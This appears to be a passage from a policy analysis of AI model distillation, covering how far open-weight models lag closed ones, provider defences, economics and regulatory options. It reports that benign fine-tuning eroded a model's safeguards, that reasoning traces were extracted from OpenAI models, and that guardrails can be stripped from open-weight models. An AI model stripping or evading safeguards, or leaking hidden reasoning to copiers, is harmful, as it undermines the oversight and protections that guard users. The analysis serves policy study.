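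| OpenThinker3 (June 2025) | Alibaba's QwQ-32B, open-weight | Yes, under its licence |
| Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 (2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, according to Anthropic | No |

Lambert recalls in Interconnects that some prominent early reasoning research built on Gemini. For one such project, s1, researchers at Stanford and other institutions collected Gemini's reasoning on 1,000 questions and fine-tuned an open Qwen model on it in under half an hour. Google's terms bar customers from building competing models, but it is debatable whether a research model competes with Gemini.

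The OpenThinker3 team compared several open models as teachers and didn't need a closed one. They got better students from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 itself scored higher on the tests. Someone building a small open model therefore has plenty of teachers to choose from, many of them free. A laboratory that wants to build the best open-weight model has far fewer, because most of the models ahead of it are closed.

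Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train all three Qwen versions, but the 151 million exchanges it counted date from May to July. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model releases, dates Qwen 3.5 Plus to 16 February and Qwen 3.6 Plus to the end of March, too early for either to have been trained on those exchanges. Opus 4.6 had been out for only eleven days when Qwen 3.5 Plus was released. Anthropic may mean updated versions of these models, or it may have left earlier copying out of its total.

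### After the weights are public

Suppose a copier distils a closed model and publishes the student's weights. Another developer can then:

1. download the student and run it on its own computers
2. generate as many answers as it likes, with the full reasoning traces and every token probability
3. train a new model on them
4. publish that model too, so that others can repeat the process

None of these steps involves the original provider, so it can't ban the second developer, limit its requests or hide anything from it. SCSP draws a similar chain from American APIs to state systems abroad, but cautions that the chain illustrates the mechanism and doesn't trace the history of every model.

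Each round of distillation probably loses some ability. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 on the AIME mathematics contest, 91% of its teacher's 79.8. If each further copy kept 91% of its teacher's score, a copy of the student would keep 83% of the original teacher's score, and a copy of that copy would keep 75%. Developers can make up some of the loss with reinforcement learning, so the real decline may be slower.

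As in the earlier example of the small company, a defence at the first API delays these later copies but doesn't make them more expensive.

The chain stops if the copier keeps its weights private. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without publishing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Epoch AI also lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through an API, so the policy was not new. Anyone who wants to distil Qwen4-Max has to query Alibaba's servers, so Alibaba, like Anthropic, now has to deal with distillation through its API.

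### Whether safeguards survive copying

Anthropic has changed how it makes its safety argument. In February, it predicted that copies were unlikely to keep a model's safeguards and warned that publishing the copies' weights would multiply the risk. In September, it stated without qualification that the safeguards it builds into Claude "do not transfer". In October, it based its argument on the companies' conduct rather than the method, saying they had released distilled models without proportionate safeguards.

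Distillation can't copy some safeguards because they aren't part of the model. Anthropic's classifiers and account checks run on its servers, and a model trained on Claude's answers doesn't acquire them. But Claude also refuses some requests by itself, and the new model can learn to do the same if its developer leaves the refusals in the training data.

Research on how imitation affects a model's safety is mixed. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitations of ChatGPT picked up some of its caution along with its style, and wrote less toxic text than the models they started from. But fine-tuning can also damage existing safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2's chat model on ordinary, harmless instructions, and the share of harmful requests it obeyed rose from 0.3% to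 about 16%. A copier that trains its own model only on coding answers could therefore weaken that model's safeguards without meaning to.

The developer's own choices probably matter more than either effect. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%. Removing training material is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people can strip the guardrails from an open-weight model, but would have to train the model to give it a skill it never learned.

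Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, is the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling American models' hacking skills while developing GLM-5.3. But the test measures what the model can do, and a model with the same skills would be just as dangerous if Zhipu had copied nothing.

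OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, also treats distillation as a safety issue. The company trained student models on coding and defensive security work. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that students given exact reasoning traces did better than those given summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. But in mathematics, Javaheri and colleagues found that rebuilt traces worked about as well as full ones. OpenAI's result is a good reason to protect the traces, but it concerns the transfer of skills and doesn't show that copies lose safeguards.

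Sokhansanj wants the government tests mentioned earlier to determine whether distillation transfers safeguards or strips them away. In a simple version, testers would train two copies of a base model, one on a closed model's answers and the other on an open-weight model's, then ask both for help with dangerous tasks. If the two behaved alike, distillation from closed models would add little to the risk that open-weight models already pose.

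### Who pays for the next model

Providers also complain that cheap copies make it harder to recover the cost of developing the original. Suppose a provider spends $1 billion on a model that earns $100 million a month after running costs, until an open-weight rival cuts this to $40 million. The provider recovers its money in 19 months if the rival appears after four months, and in 13 months if it appears after eight. These figures are invented, but a six-month difference matters because most models become outdated within a year or so.

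Open models put pressure on prices. In a September comparison, Mozilla found an open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 on a widely used index, at 30% of the price. However, an open-weight model that wasn't distilled from another company's model would push prices down in the same way, so a provider's complaint about distillation covers only the losses caused by copying, which nobody has measured.

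Customers also keep paying for the best model. Interconnects describes a market in which a task becomes far cheaper once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making new, more valuable tasks possible. If that continues, a provider can lose older tasks to open models and still make money from newer ones, as long as its newest model offers something customers will pay extra for.

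### The case against broad rules

In a commentary, Sokhansanj argues that badly aimed measures could keep legitimate open models out of the market and leave AI in the hands of the few companies with the most computing power and user data. Sokhansanj adds that those companies built their models on open-source software, published research and "the commons of human knowledge", and objects to a system in which they can train on everyone's work but legally forbid anyone to train on theirs.

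Anthropic can fairly reply that using public text doesn't entitle anybody to open thousands of accounts under false names. It also calls distillation a legitimate method and says it objects to covert campaigns on an industrial scale. But its restrictions apply to honest start-ups as well as fraudulent ones. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms, and that Fable 5's hidden limits would enforce this rule.

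Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, opposes action against Chinese distillers. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) quotes him as saying "I would do nothing" and suggesting that there could be "an American distillation regime". Y Combinator invests in many companies that would benefit from cheaper models. Such a regime would help American open-weight developers who obey the terms of service and now compete with Chinese developers who allegedly don't. It would also take away providers' control over who trains on their models' outputs, so they would probably respond by returning less information through their APIs or selling to fewer people.

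Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives examples of what open AI makes possible. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. Mozilla is right that people need models they can own and change. But neither example seems to depend on copying Claude or GPT, so both are better arguments against restricting open weights than against restricting distillation.

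### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or better score to when the open model's weights became public. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

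| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. By 3 December it had reached 93 days, though K3.1 Pro hadn't changed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, about three months more than the leading Chinese model. Closed laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

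Most other measures give a larger gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

| What the measure covers | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Many tests combined (Epoch AI, January to May 2026) | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks that models can finish (Mozilla, 2026) | About 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry, October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
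| Furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI, September 2026) | About 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between the last two rows matters to anyone who judges a model by published scores. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions can end up in training data. Both are less likely with a private test, so it is probably a better guide to how a model will handle new work.

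It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is growing or shrinking. Mozilla finds that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). For open models the length doubles every 3.9 months, and at those rates they would catch up in about eleven months. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap rose from around three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026.

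### The months since October

Moonshot, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro eleven days after Anthropic announced its defences on 12 October. The model's lag at release was a month shorter than that of Kimi K3, so the defences might seem to have made no difference.

*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity in a campaign against OpenAI's own models to the first week of July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI linked part of that campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. If both companies' accusations are right, Moonshot had months to collect answers before October, and K3.1 Pro could have been trained on all of them.

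OpenAI's models also stayed easier to copy for longer. O'Shei reports that in one of OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. A copier shut out of Claude in October could have switched to GPT-6 Astra.

Even a successful defence would take time to show up in the lag between open and closed models. Suppose open models had been improving as fast as closed ones, and the defences slowed them to 80% of that speed. The lag would then grow by 0.2 months every month. After two months it would have grown by about 12 days, far less than the normal variation between releases. After two years it would have grown from 4 months to 8.8.

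A fairer test would use models whose developers gathered their training data after the defences were in place, and would compare accused laboratories with others:

effect = (change in the accused laboratories' lag) − (change in the other laboratories' lag)

If the lag grew from three months to five for the accused laboratories and from six to seven for other open developers, the defences might account for the extra month. This comparison removes causes that affect all open developers, such as a sudden advance by a closed laboratory. It would underestimate the defences' effect if the other developers distil from the accused laboratories' open models, because they would then fall behind too.

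### If the defences hold

Over the next two to three years, the gap could widen because all the leading providers protect their models about equally well. One provider can't widen it alone, since a copier needs only one good teacher model. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was hopeful in July about a technical solution.

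Closed providers would gain the most, because each new model would have longer to earn money before a cheap substitute appeared. Companies that make both closed and open models, such as Google and OpenAI, would also gain, because they can distil their own closed models into open-weight ones, while an independent laboratory would have no such teacher model. Open-weight models would continue to improve, but more of them might come from the companies that already lead the closed market.

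If the defences work, the accused laboratories should fall further behind on private benchmarks over several releases, and by more than other laboratories do. A wider gap alone wouldn't prove that the defences worked. Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed laboratories may be able to use customer feedback directly in RL, which would put them further ahead even if nobody had ever copied them.

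### If copiers adapt

The gap could instead stay at a few months, because copiers can still rebuild reasoning from summaries, buy recorded conversations or turn to whichever provider is least protected. Laboratories can also replace some of the copied data with more RL of their own.

The resellers and people who use cheap open models would gain, while honest customers of the closed providers would put up with the restrictions and get little in return. O'Shei points out that an agent's reasoning is often the first sign that the agent is going wrong, so hiding that reasoning can let a faulty process run longer before anyone stops it.

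On this path, the lag would stay between two and six months while providers reported less and less extraction. The same pattern would appear if the laboratories had never needed the copied data. To tell these explanations apart, a provider could look for its watermark in new open-weight models and track what resellers charge for recorded conversations. A rising price would suggest that copiers still want the data and are finding it harder to get.

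Adaptation seems the most likely outcome for the next year or so. The lag at release has stayed between about two and six months for the models Raschka lists since 2024, and copiers have several methods that the October defences don't block. The longer-term forecast is less certain because it depends on how much future models gain from answers that only a closed model can supply.

### If the leaders restrict access

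Providers could also stop selling their strongest models to the public, either to prevent copying or to keep dangerous skills away from most people. Anthropic already limits Claude Mythos to approved customers. The public currently loses little from this, because Fable has the same general abilities. It would lose much more if providers held back a whole generation of models.

Suppose the best closed model on public sale is d months behind the best restricted one, and the best open-weight model is L months behind it. Open-weight models lead the public market when

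d > L

If open-weight models lag closed ones by four months and a provider waits six months before selling a new model to everybody, open-weight models would be better than the provider's publicly available models for the last two months of the wait. During those two months, companies without approval would have no reason to pay more for a worse closed model.

But restricting the best models would also deprive copiers of their best teachers, so L would probably grow. A laboratory that relied on copying would slow down once it caught up with the closed models on public sale, while one that could make progress through its own RL would overtake them. This path would therefore benefit the open-weight developers who depend least on distillation and the companies that host their models. Approved customers would have an advantage over everyone else, including most small firms and universities.

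In a milder version, nobody restricts anything. Lambert expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive work, such as automating a company's back office, because they are cheap and good enough. According to Interconnects, the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability. Open developers still need revenue to pay for training, and a lab that can't earn enough from open weights may keep its next model private.

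For each new closed model, it is worth tracking the delay between approved customers getting it and everybody being able to buy it. If that delay is regularly longer than the time by which open-weight models trail closed ones, open models have a chance to take the public market. It also matters whether Moonshot and others keep publishing the weights of their best models. Moonshot did so with K3.1 Pro, but Alibaba did not with Qwen4-Max.

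### Whom each rule would spare

Governments could ban fraud in gaining access to a model, ban training on a model's outputs without permission, or limit the release of weights. Each rule would reach different people:

| Who is affected | Ban on fraudulent access | Ban on training on outputs without permission | Limits on releasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that uses thousands of false accounts | Caught | Caught | Caught only if it publishes weights |
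| Laboratory that buys recorded conversations | Missed, unless the rule covers buyers | Caught | Caught only if it publishes weights |
| University group that distils through its own account | Spared | Caught, unless exempt | Caught if it publishes a strong model |
| Start-up that distils an open-weight model under its licence | Spared | Unclear if that model is itself a copy | Caught if it publishes a strong model |
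| Open-weight developer that copied nobody | Spared | Spared, but may have to prove it | Caught |

A ban on fraudulent access does the least harm to honest developers. The s1 researchers could still have done their work, provided they used their own account. Investigators could enforce the ban with evidence about accounts and payments, without having to prove how somebody trained a model. Its main gap is the trade in recorded conversations. Lawmakers could narrow that gap by making it illegal to buy conversations that the seller obtained by fraud.

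A ban on training on outputs closes that gap but affects far more people. AI-written text is all over the web, so a developer who had never opened an account with an AI provider could be accused of training on its outputs and be unable to disprove it. A start-up that followed an open-weight model's licence could get into trouble because of something the model's developer did earlier. Large companies could afford lawyers and record-keeping more easily than smaller competitors. A research exemption would protect universities but not start-ups.

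Of the three rules, only limits on releasing weights directly address the spread of dangerous skills, and they don't require proof of copying. But they do nothing about a copier that keeps its model private, and they burden developers who have copied nobody. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against it. An American limit wouldn't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing its weights, although it could stop American companies from using them.

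A government worried about fraud can punish fraud regardless of how the copier uses the answers. If it is worried about hacking or biological weapons, it would do better to test models for those skills before release, because honest development doesn't make a dangerous model safer.
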